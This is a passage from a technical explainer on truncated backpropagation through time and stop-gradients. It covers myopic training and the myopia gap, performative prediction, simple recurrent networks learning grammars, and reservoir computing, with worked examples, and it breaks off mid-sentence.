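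| Window 1's target | Read | Cut training | Total loss | Full credit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r$ fixed at 1 | $w=1$ | 2 | $w=2$ | 1 |
| 1 | $r$ learned | $w=1$, $r=3$ | 0 | $w=1$, $r=3$ | 0 |
| 0 | $r$ learned | $w=0$ | 4.5 | small $w$, large $r$ | near 0 |

When the model can learn how to read its memory, the form in which it writes the information matters little. Cutting the gradient does damage when the first window's own task doesn't train the model to keep that information in any form.

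### Updates that follow no single loss

In the version with $r$ fixed at 1, the best point for the two windows together is $w=2$. If training starts there with the gradient cut, it moves $w$ back towards 1. Every step lowers window 1's loss, but the total loss rises from 1 to 2.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), which also studies looped transformers, observes that a truncated update is the exact gradient of a loss in which the earlier state is a constant, so "every update descends a well-defined objective". This is correct for any single update. In the example, window 2's update descends $\tfrac12(rs-3)^2$, where $s$ is the number it received. But when training changes $w$, $s$ changes too, and so does window 2's objective at its next update. The updates taken together therefore need not descend any single objective.

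Calculus offers a test of whether a common objective exists. If an update is the gradient of some smooth function of $w$ and $r$, the derivative of its $w$ component with respect to $r$ must equal the derivative of its $r$ component with respect to $w$, because both are the same mixed second derivative. For cut training the components are $w-1$ and $w(rw-3)$, so the two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}(w-1) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,w(rw-3) = 2rw-3$$

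The cut update's two cross derivatives are equal only on the curve $rw = 1.5$. At the resting point $w=1$, $r=3$, they are 0 and 3. The cut update is not the gradient of any function on any region of the plane, because a gradient's cross derivatives would be equal throughout the region. Restoring the missing term $r(rw-3)$ makes both derivatives $2rw-3$. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) applies this test in reinforcement learning, where training maximises reward. For every discount factor (the factor that reduces the weight of later rewards) below 1, it constructs a small decision problem in which an update summed over an episode fails the test everywhere.

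*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses "semi-gradient" for an update that differentiates only some occurrences of the model, and warns that such updates can circle forever without progress. The two-window example cannot circle because the update for $w$ does not depend on $r$, so the write settles first and the read then adjusts to it. Circling requires the write and the read to affect each other's updates, which becomes possible when the windows share parameters.

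A semi-gradient can also be better than the true gradient. Shen and colleagues study flow maps, models that turn noise into images in a few steps. They prove that, for a training method called MeanFlow, the correct flow map is the only resting point of the semi-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the correct map is not a resting point. The proof assumes the model has unlimited capacity, because it works with functions instead of network parameters. For the paper's wider class of objectives, a resting point is a function that equals the target computed from it, and there may be several such functions or none.

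### One parameter in both windows

To imitate the shared parameters of a recurrent network, let window 1 write $\theta$ and window 2 multiply the number it receives by the same $\theta$. The update is then

$$\text{cut: } (\theta-1)+\theta(\theta^2-3), \qquad \text{full: } (\theta-1)+2\theta(\theta^2-3)$$

The factor 2 appears because $\theta$ affects window 2's result through both the write and the read, and the cut keeps only the read's contribution to the gradient. From a positive starting value, $\theta$ settles at about 1.62 with the cut and about 1.67 with full credit. If window 1 had its own parameter, it would write 1, so window 2's loss has changed the write considerably even though no credit crossed the boundary.

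The change looks like credit because, in this case, the same increase in $\theta$ improves both the read and the write. If window 2 multiplies by $2-\theta$ instead, lowering $\theta$ gives a larger multiplier, so window 2's update pushes $\theta$ down, and cut training settles at 0.285. This also shrinks the write, so window 2 multiplies 0.285 by 1.715 and produces 0.49. At $\theta=1$ it would have produced 1, which is closer to its target of 3. Both windows end up with a higher loss than at $\theta=1$, where training with full credit settles.

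| Window 2 multiplies by | Cut training | Total loss | Full credit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | $\theta=1.62$ | 0.264 | $\theta=1.67$ | 0.247 |
| $2-\theta$ | $\theta=0.285$ | 3.41 | $\theta=1$ | 2 |

When parameters are shared, training on a later window also changes how the model writes in earlier windows, in whatever direction happens to improve reading in the later one. The same side effect applies to a model that writes and reads notes with the same weights. Rewarding it for using old notes well can change the notes it writes, for better or worse, even if training never evaluates a note by its later use.

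### Myopic models and the myopia gap

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give a formal definition of a model that does its best at each step with no regard for later ones. They study transformers, the networks behind most language models, in which the computation at each position in a text can read the hidden states of all earlier positions. Each position has its own loss, and the definitions carry over if we read "window" for "position". Let $\ell_i$ be the expected loss at position $i$, and suppose for now that each position has its own parameters $\theta_i$. The model is myopic if

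$$\tilde\theta_i \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_{i-1},\theta_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Each position minimises its own loss with the earlier parameters held fixed. The myopia gap is the total loss of the best myopic model minus that of the best model of any kind, so it is never negative. In the three versions of the write-and-read example, the gap is 1, 0 and 4.5.

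Shared parameters need a different definition. Minimising $\ell_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$ would also choose $\theta$ for its effect on earlier positions, and this is the influence that the definition should exclude. Wu and colleagues therefore use two copies of the parameters:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The copy $\tilde\theta$ produces the past and stays fixed, while the minimisation varies only the copy that handles the present. The model is myopic if the best value for the present copy is also $\tilde\theta$. The resting points 1.62 and 0.285 both meet this condition, with gaps of about 0.017 and 1.41.

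There can be several myopic solutions. The gap refers to the best of them, so a training run may settle at a worse one. For example, when window 2 multiplies by $\theta$, $\theta=-1$ is also a myopic solution, and training that starts below about $-0.62$ settles there with a total loss of 4.

Wu and colleagues also split the gap into a myopia bonus, the improvement in the present loss from ignoring the future, and a myopia malus, the resulting increase in later losses. With $r$ fixed at 1, moving from $w=2$ to $w=1$ lowers window 1's loss by 0.5 and raises window 2's by 1.5, which gives the gap of 1. The gap can be small because the bonus and malus are both small, or because both are large and nearly cancel. In the second case, the fully trained model puts substantial resources into preparing for later positions, with little net benefit.

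Wu and colleagues prove that cut training reaches a myopic solution when each position has separate parameters, every $\ell_i$ is smooth and strongly convex, and the steps are small enough. A smooth loss has a gradient that changes at a limited rate. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, so it has a single minimum. The proof takes the positions in order. The first position's updates do not depend on any later parameters, so $\theta_1$ converges as in ordinary training. The second position's past is then almost constant, so $\theta_2$ converges as well, and so on to the last position.

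For shared parameters the theorem needs a further condition, which Wu and colleagues call forward bias. Write $f(\tilde\theta,\theta)$ for the sum in the definition above. For a single parameter, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta^2} + \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\tilde\theta\,\partial\theta} > 0 \quad \text{wherever } \tilde\theta=\theta$$

With many parameters the sum is a matrix, which must be positive definite and must not stretch some directions too much more than others. An update to $\theta$ changes the slope that training follows both directly and by changing the past used in the next update. Forward bias requires that the effect through the past never outweigh the direct one. In the one-parameter example with the prediction $\theta+as$, the sum is $1+a$. Training converged for $a=-0.75$, where the sum is positive, and diverged for $a=-2$, where it is negative.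 Wu and colleagues consider the condition plausible for transformers because the past affects the present only through attention, while the present computation also has other parameters.

Forward bias helps training settle but does not affect how good the solution is. When window 2 multiplies by $2-\theta$, the sum is $3\theta^2-4\theta+4$, which is positive for every $\theta$, so training converges from any starting value. It settles at a total loss of 3.41, although 2 was possible.

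### Stable and optimal predictions

The same distinction appears in research on predictions that change what they predict. If a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and distinguish two goals:

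$$\theta_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is taken into account. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it induces, treating those data as fixed, so retraining on them would return the same model. The definition of stability has the same form as the myopic definition for shared parameters, with the induced data in place of the carried state. Repeated gradient descent, one of the paper's training methods, samples data from the distribution the current model induces and differentiates the loss but not the distribution, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the data.

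Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either $1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, so the prediction shifts the true probability by an amount that depends on $\varepsilon$. Under squared error the stable model is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $x=1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75 per cent, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. Overstating the odds makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the optimal model's expected loss is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. In this example, training with full credit produces a model that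 steers the data and predicts the odds less accurately. A developer might accept the stable model's slightly higher loss to avoid that.

Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two kinds of solution:

$$\|\theta_{\text{opt}}-\theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The bound assumes that the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data and is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature at least $\gamma$. It also assumes that a change in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of that change, where the shift is measured by the earth mover's distance (how much probability has to move, and how far).

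In the write-and-read example, if $r$ stays at 1, $w$ is restricted to values from 0 to 3, and the boundary passes on only $\varepsilon w$, then $\gamma=1$, $L_z=3$, and the bound on the distance between the stable and optimal writes is $6\varepsilon$. If a tenth of the written value gets through, those writes are 1 and 1.29, and the bound is 0.6. If all of it gets through, they are 1 and 2, and the bound is 6, twice the length of the permitted range. The bound is useful only when what the model writes has little effect on what it later reads. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal.

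Training needs further conditions to reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining, with a full minimisation each time, converges if the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and $\beta$-smooth and $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Single gradient steps need a somewhat smaller $\varepsilon$. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Their counterexample for strong convexity uses the loss $\beta y\theta$ for $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, with the outcome $y=\varepsilon\theta$. The only stable point is 0, but from any other start retraining jumps between 1 and $-1$ forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the data change abruptly with $\theta$, there may be no stable point at all. For example, there is none when the model has to use $\theta$ to predict an outcome that is 0 for $\theta\ge\tfrac12$ and 1 otherwise.

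### Without convexity

The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, so a minimum is usually not unique. The convergence theorems of Wu and colleagues and of Perdomo and colleagues, and the distance bound, therefore do not apply to deep networks as stated. The definitions of myopic and stable models still make sense, though nobody can verify in practice that a large network has reached an exact minimum of either kind.

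*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) recovers part of the convergence result. The proof relies on many losses, such as squared error, being strongly convex in the predictions even when they are not convex in the parameters. If the data distribution responds weakly enough to the predictions, repeated retraining brings a neural network's predictions close to a unique stable solution. The remaining distance depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor. In simulated credit scoring with a small two-layer network, retraining converged in the settings where the theorem predicted it.

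In exchange, the theorem uses a stricter measure of how the data respond, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is infinite when one distribution gives weight to outcomes that are impossible under the other. In the write-and-read example, changing $w$ from 1 to 1.1 replaces one certain value with another, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The same holds for any hidden state determined by the input, if we treat that state as the data. The theorem is better suited to notes that a language model samples at random, because a small change in the parameters alters the probabilities of many possible notes without making any of them impossible. The divergence would still have to be small. The theorem also covers retraining to a full minimum each time, whereas a developer would normally take a limited number of gradient steps.

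The available result is weaker for gradient steps on a non-convex loss. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) proves convergence to what it calls a biased stationary performative stable solution, where the gradient with the induced data held fixed is small but not necessarily zero. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), concludes that convergence to an exact stable point cannot be expected without convexity. The loss can also be large where the cut gradient is small. In the write-and-read example, the cut gradient at $w=0$ is exactly zero and the loss is 4.5.

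Schiller and Müller relate the resting point of truncated training to the full loss without assuming convexity. They start from their bound on the gradient error, which keeps the full gradient small at such a point if influence fades with distance, and add the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum $L^*$. In its usual form, with a constant $\mu>0$ (unrelated to the coin's $\mu$), it gives

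$$L(\theta)-L^* \le \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2}{2\mu}$$

A non-convex loss can satisfy this condition, but the condition rules out poor local minima, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. The formula also shows why influence must fade. With $r$ fixed at 1, the write-and-read example satisfies the condition with $\mu=2$. At the cut solution $w=1$, the full gradient is $-2$, and the formula gives an excess loss of at most 1, which is exactly the myopia gap. The full gradient is large there because the written value crosses the boundary undiminished.

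None of these results bounds the myopia gap of a deep network that depends heavily on its memory. To find out how much such a network loses when credit stops at a boundary, one has to train it with and without the cut.

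## Information carried because it helps at once

Training with truncated BPTT can put useful information into the state carried between windows without sending any credit back along that path. Researchers disagree about whether a network can therefore learn to use information from before its window. Bird (2021), in *Backpropagation Through Time For Networks With Long-Term Dependencies*, holds that it can learn only dependencies shorter than the window. Bird infers this limit from how far the gradient reaches and reports no experiment. The inference is right about credit but overlooks the causal path through the carried state. Tallec and Ollivier make the weaker claim that longer dependencies are hard to learn, and they note, citing Sutskever, that a carried state may hold information about the distant past that the network can exploit. Elsayed and colleagues take a similar view even of a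 one-step window.

Suppose the state $h_{t-1}$ already differs according to the narrator's name, and the name helps to predict the text at step $t$. The network computes its prediction from $h_t$, so the name can only help if $h_t$ contains it too. The loss at step $t$ therefore trains the network to pass the name from $h_{t-1}$ into $h_t$. This requires no credit from later steps, because the network is only learning how to use an input it already has. If the name also helps at step $t+1$, the loss there trains the network to pass it on again. If the name helps at each of 300 consecutive steps, this preserves it for all 300, even though each update backpropagates through only one step. With a longer truncation window, the steps where the name helps can be further apart, up to roughly the length of the window. Beyond that distance, training no longer reinforces keeping the name.

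### Grammars learned with one step of credit

The clearest early tests used the simple recurrent network, designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. After each step, the network copies its hidden state into context units, which are extra inputs at the next step. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the current prediction and treats the context units as fixed inputs. This amounts to truncated BPTT with a one-step window and a hidden state carried from each step to the next.

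In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained such networks to predict the next letter in strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows labelled with letters, and a walk from the start node to the end node spells out a string such as TXS or PTVV. Each of the five letters labels two arrows that lead to different continuations, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict what can follow. After 60,000 training strings, a network with only three hidden units accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings and rejected every ungrammatical string among 130,000 random ones.

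Two letters of context are usually enough in that grammar. A harder version limited strings to eight letters, so the legal next letters depend on how many came before. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be P or V. After TSSSXXV, it can only be V, because the ending that starts with P would make the string too long. A network with 15 hidden units, trained on 21 of the 43 possible strings, gave P and V activations of 0.54 and 0.48 in the first case and 0.02 and 0.97 in the second. Some predictions of this kind require six letters of context. The window was one step long, so Bird's limit does not hold in general.

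The order in which the network learned fits the step-by-step mechanism. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues stopped another network every 50 passes through the data and compared its predictions with the best ones possible from a given number of preceding letters. At the first two tests, its predictions matched those based on the current letter alone. Later they matched those based on two letters, then three, and so on, and the longest contexts took much more training than the short ones. Early in training, the patterns in the context units keep changing as the weights change, so the network cannot learn anything consistent from them. Once the hidden state reliably encodes the current letter, the next step receives a reliable record of the previous letter. When the network uses that record, the step after it receives a record of two letters.

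### When the material in between ignores the cue

In all these tasks, the information was of some use at every step. The researchers then built a grammar in which it might not be useful at every step. The first letter is T or P, and the last letter is always the same as the first. The same embedded string can appear between either pair, as in T-PVV-T and P-PVV-P, so the network can predict the last letter only from the first.

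In the symmetrical version, the embedded letters have the same probabilities whether the string began with T or P, so the first letter doesn't help with prediction until the end. In the asymmetrical version, some arrows inside the embedding are more likely after T and others after P. The researchers tested both networks on strings from the symmetrical grammar. They counted a prediction as undecided if neither T nor P clearly dominated the output. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) reports an earlier version of the same comparison.

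| Experiment | Cue useful inside the embedding? | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleeremans and colleagues | no | predicted both letters regardless of the cue | | |
| Cleeremans and colleagues | slightly | 66.9% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | no | 75% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | slightly | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The levels differ considerably between the two papers, probably because the later networks trained on more than twice as many letters and on somewhat shorter strings. Within each paper, though, the bias made the cue much more likely to survive. String length is a possible confound in the later experiment, where the biased training strings averaged 5.8 letters and the unbiased ones 6.5. In the earlier experiment, the strings averaged 7 letters in both conditions, and the bias still helped.

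A modest bias is enough because keeping the cue then slightly reduces the error at many steps. Suppose a certain letter comes next 80 per cent of the time if the string began with T and 20 per cent of the time if it began with P. Without the cue, the best prediction is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. With the cue, the network can predict 0.8 or 0.2, which lowers the error to 0.16.

The cue does not have to be informative in every string, either. In the biased grammar of 1989, some embeddings, such as PVPXVV, were exactly as likely after T as after P. The network still learned to carry the cue through embeddings, because doing so lowered the loss across the whole set. The test on unbiased strings also worked because the network had learned to keep the first letter through embeddings in general, including those where the letter brought no benefit until the end of the string.

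In the 1989 experiment, accuracy was very high for short embeddings but fell to chance at seven letters. The unbiased network of 1991 likewise did best with embeddings of three or four letters. Its 75 per cent result also shows that a cue can last a few steps without being immediately useful, since a hidden state retains traces of its inputs even when training does not require them.

Cleeremans and Destrebecqz (1997), in *Incremental Sequence Learning*, say that material must be "prediction-relevant" at every step for the network to maintain it. They describe an earlier experiment by Cleeremans in which people pressed keys in response to sequences with the same two kinds of embedding. People's reactions showed that they anticipated the likely ending in both conditions, while the simple recurrent network learned it only in the asymmetrical one. The task could therefore be learned from the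 sequences alone. Cleeremans and Destrebecqz note that some other networks of similar complexity, such as those that keep a buffer of recent inputs, do not have this limitation.

How often the limitation matters depends on the data. In sentences like "the dog that chased its tail is playful" and "the dogs that chased each other are playful", the number of the first noun affects both the verb at the end and which words are likely in between. All three papers use such examples to argue that completely independent embeddings are unusual in language. The argument is plausible for grammatical number, which influences many nearby words. It is weaker for an isolated fact, such as a telephone number that appears once and isn't needed for fifty pages.

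### How training can erase a cue

Training can actively erase a cue that has no immediate use, rather than just let it fade. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues consider the sequences PSSSP and TSSST. After each S but the last, the correct prediction is the same in both sequences, so training pushes the network towards the same hidden state in both. But the network can predict the last letter only if the two states still differ.

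A small calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose the hidden states in the two sequences differ by $d$, and the output responds to that difference with weight $a$. The outputs then differ by $ad$, although both should equal the same target. The best the network can do is to miss by $ad/2$ in each direction, and half the squared error, added over both sequences, is

$$2\cdot\tfrac12\left(\frac{ad}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2d^2}{4}$$

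Training can lower this loss by shrinking $d$, which erases the cue from the state, or by shrinking $a$, which leaves the cue in the state but reduces its effect on the output. Once $a$ is zero, this loss no longer shrinks $d$. However, the network uses the same output weights at every step, so $a$ has to grow again when the network learns to use the cue for the final prediction. This can disturb the intermediate predictions and cause training to shrink $d$ again.

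This explains why, in some of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' runs, the total error first fell and then rose sharply as the network got better at the shared middle of the sequences and lost the information it needed at the end. More training made this worse. The two-window example with a fixed read behaved the same way when training started from its best point.

More hidden units help because the network can keep the cue in a part of its state that barely affects the current output. With 15 hidden units, the network learned to tell PSSSP from TSSST after a long plateau and about 10,000 passes through the two sequences. The researchers then varied the network from 7 to 120 hidden units and the number of letters in the middle from 2 to 12. Larger networks learned faster, especially with long gaps, but training time grew exponentially with the gap at every size. A larger state makes longer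 gaps manageable, but training still does not reward the network for keeping the cue.

### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

Wu and colleagues name two reasons a state can contain information that is useful later. Breadcrumbs are information that a network computes because it helps now, and that also happens to help later. Pre-caching means computing something that does not help now, because training has rewarded its later use. It therefore requires credit from the later loss. The biased grammar produces breadcrumbs, because the state still contains the first letter at the end only as a result of that letter improving the prediction of the next one.

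To separate the two, they train transformers with and without that credit. In the myopic version, each position attends to detached copies of the earlier hidden states, so its loss cannot change how those positions computed them. Training still adjusts the weights used to read the copies. The myopia gap is the extra loss of the best myopic model, and it measures how much the model depends on pre-caching.

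They first built a task that should make pre-caching necessary. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The target is

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The model only has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, but has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number never helps at the current position, but it may help at any of the next ten.

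The models had two layers. Pre-caching makes the task easy because every position computes one sine in its first layer, and the second layer adds up the sines from the ten earlier positions. Without it, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
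|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The models trained with full credit nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than always predicting zero. Wu and colleagues also examined the hidden states. In the full-credit models, a linear readout of the first layer recovered the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier ones. The second layer also contained information about the earlier sines, as expected from the two-stage solution. The readout could not have computed the sine itself, because a number and the sine of ten times that number have almost no linear correlation.

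At $p = 0.01$, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. With full credit, the model still learned to compute it, because doing so has little downside and occasionally helps a great deal.

The myopic models could access every raw number through attention, but they had too little computation left at the moment of use to turn ten numbers into a sum of sines. A myopic model with a larger second layer might have managed it. Wu and colleagues therefore treat breadcrumbs and pre-caching as properties of the model and the data together. Similarly, keeping the right facts in a state that crosses a boundary may not be enough if the later computation cannot process them in time.

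The same effect appears in multiplication, a less artificial problem. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had at most three digits, both kinds of training gave nearly perfect results. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, accuracy was 99 per cent with full credit and 26 per cent with myopic training. For two eight-digit numbers, both models failed completely. The gap was largest for problems that a model could solve reliably only by preparing in advance.

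Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to either five places or ten. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so myopic training doesn't reward any other computation at that position. A model trained with full credit can use the position to work on the product. The longer padding improved the full-credit model but harmed the myopic one, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input also made it harder for the myopic model to find the relevant digits.

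### The gap in language models

The result on ordinary text was very different. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 64-token passages and measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the actual next token.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 |
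| Present-only model reading the fully trained model's past states | 3.26 |

Access to past states lowered the loss by 2.05 with full credit and by 1.93 with myopic training. The myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of the past, although its training never rewarded earlier positions for being useful to later ones. Information that helps predict the next word, such as the topic or the grammatical structure, mostly also helps predict the words after it.

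The remaining gap of 0.12 comes from later positions in each passage, as one would expect. On a long sample of text from books, the myopic model did better than the fully trained one at the first positions, where it could devote all its computation to the next token. It fell behind as the preceding text grew longer, because its computation at earlier positions had produced less that was useful for later tokens.

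The gap could be small because the model prepares little, or because large benefits and drawbacks of preparation nearly cancel. The last row of the table helps to distinguish between these explanations. Wu and colleagues froze the fully trained model and used it to supply the past states to a second model that only had to predict the next token. The second model improved the loss by just 0.02, so the fully trained model was giving up very little present accuracy for the future.

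The result has two limits. The passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment covers dependencies within a few sentences. The model also used attention, which gives each position direct access to every earlier hidden state, so a fact has to be useful only once, at the position that computes it, and nothing in between can erase it. A recurrent network has to keep the fact in a fixed-size state through every intermediate update, as in the grammar experiments, so it could well lose more from the same cut.

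Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia language models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, and they judge it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. They attribute this growth to larger models being able to prepare for later tokens in ways that small ones cannot. If they are right, the small gap in GPT-2 is a poor guide to the gap in the much larger models now in use.

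The evidence for the trend is less direct than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have required more data than the experiment used, so Wu and colleagues started from the published Pythia models, which had already learned with full credit, and trained them further on 10 million passages with or without the cut. The gap could look too small if the myopic models retained some preparation from their original training, or too large if they had too little time to reorganise around the cut. If larger models need longer to reorganise, part of the gap's growth with model size could come from this way of training.

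Wu and colleagues also studied copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model saved at different points in its original training. They split the gradient into the part that improves the prediction at the current position and the part that improves later predictions. The first part was consistently larger, so most of the pressure on that model came from predicting the next token. A smaller pressure can still shape what a model learns if it persists.

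### Passes that share a target

Breadcrumbs should be most dependable when the earlier and later computations have the same goal, as they do in two reasoning models from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model. Each model makes several passes at the same puzzle, and training compares its answer with the correct solution after every pass. Each later pass starts from the internal state left by the previous one, but a stop-gradient prevents its loss from changing how earlier passes prepared that state.

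The target stays the same on every pass, so a state that brings the current answer closer to the solution is usually also a better starting point for the next pass. This is as if, in the write-and-read example, the first window's own task trained the write to contain what the second window needs. Looped transformers have this advantage too, yet truncation still removed about a third of their gain from looping.

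A shared target also does not reward a pass for changes that help only later passes. If a pass made its answer temporarily worse to explore a different approach, its own loss would penalise it immediately, and it would receive no credit for a later pass's success.

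## Learning to read what was stored without training

Breadcrumbs depend on the earlier task happening to train the network to keep the right information. A designer can remove that dependence by fixing how information enters the state and training only how the network uses it. In the write-and-read example with a target of 0 for window 1, cut training ended with a total loss of 4.5. If we freeze the write at its starting value of 1, the read rises to 3 and the total loss is 0.5, all in window 1.

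Truncation does not interfere with learning to read the stored state. Suppose the network computes its output as $\hat y_t = R h_t$, where $R$ is a matrix of output weights. The derivative of the loss at step $t$ with respect to $R$ depends only on the output error at that step and on $h_t$. As long as the output does not feed back into the network, no state depends on $R$, so truncation drops no terms and even a one-step window gives the exact gradient for $R$.

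### Fixed random networks

Reservoir computing takes this idea to its limit. The reservoir is a recurrent network with random, fixed weights, and it doesn't have to be built for a particular task. Training adjusts only the output weights. Jaeger (2001) arrived at this approach from engineering in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*. Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002) arrived at it independently from models of neural circuits in the brain, in *Real-time computing without stable states*.

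Jaeger describes the state as an "echo" of the input history. In a network with this property, the effect of the starting state dies out, and the current state depends only on the inputs so far. In practice, he draws sparse random connections and scales them until the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1 in absolute value, which roughly means that old activity shrinks from step to step.

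In one example, Jaeger fed a sine wave into a reservoir of 100 units with about 5 per cent of the possible connections. The target was half the seventh power of the input. He ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100, and fitted the output weights to the other 200 by linear regression. The mean squared error on new data was about $4\times10^{-15}$. The random connections made each unit distort the wave differently, so the regression was only needed to find a weighted sum of these distortions that matched the target. *Harnessing nonlinearity* (Jaeger and Haas, 2004) reported that the method predicted a chaotic time series 2,400 times more accurately than earlier techniques.

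### How much a fixed state can hold

Researchers measure a reservoir's memory by feeding it random numbers and training a separate readout for each delay $k$ to recover the input from $k$ steps earlier. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) gives the usual formula, which sums the squared correlations between each delayed input and the readout's reconstruction $y_k$:

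$$MC = \sum_{k} \mathrm{corr}^2\big(u(t-k),\, y_k(t)\big)$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Jaeger showed that if the inputs are independent, the sum cannot exceed the number of units $N$. A chain of $N$ units, each passing its value to the next, reaches this limit because it holds the last $N$ inputs exactly. Other networks may spread the same capacity over many more delays, with less accurate recall at each.

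Many reservoirs fall short of the limit. The echo property requires the influence of old inputs to fade, and *Reservoir memory machines* (2020) concludes that this limits these networks to short-term memory. *Edge of Stability Echo State Network* (2023) combines an ordinary nonlinear reservoir with a linear one that rotates its state without shrinking it, and reaches the theoretical maximum in experiments. In theory, purely linear networks have a capacity of exactly $N$ whenever the inputs can move the state in every direction, but *Memory of Recurrent Networks* notes that many published measurements don't match this.

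The bound applies to a stream in which every input is independent and equally worth remembering. If only a few inputs matter, a small reservoir can remember them for much longer. *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks* (Jaeger, 2012) tested an addition task with sequences of at least 10,000 steps. One input channel carries random numbers, and the other marks two of them in the first half of the sequence. At the end, the network has to output their average. With 100 units, all 100 randomly generated networks passed, and the largest error in 100,000 test sequences was 0.0034, below the permitted 0.04.

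The output weights in that experiment averaged about 1.6 billion in absolute size because the two numbers had left only minute traces in the state, which the readout had to amplify. The readout would have amplified any noise as well, but the simulated network had none. Information can therefore be present in a state and still be of little practical use if later computation has to extract it from a trace this faint.

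Jaeger also chose a few global settings by hand for each task, including the size of the reservoir, the strength of its inputs and how slowly its state changed. In a related task, the network must output the product of the two marked numbers. When he scaled both input channels alike, he used 300 units to solve it over 200 steps and 1,000 units over 500 steps. When he made the marker 100 times stronger than the numbers, 100 units were enough for 200 steps and 300 units were enough for 1,000 steps. He used his knowledge of which input mattered to shape what the reservoirs stored without gradients, which greatly reduced the number of units needed.

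### A fixed write with searchable addresses

Elsayed and colleagues apply the reservoir principle only to writing to memory. Their network, Streaming Recurrent Memory (SRM), learns from a stream of data without storing past inputs, so it trains with a one-step window. With that window, trainable write parameters would respond only to the loss at the moment of writing, when the network has no feedback about what it will need later. SRM therefore writes every input to memory by a fixed rule and learns how to retrieve it.

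The memory is a matrix $H_t$. At each step the network adds a value $v_t$ under an address $k_t$, called a key, and later retrieves information with a query $q_t$:

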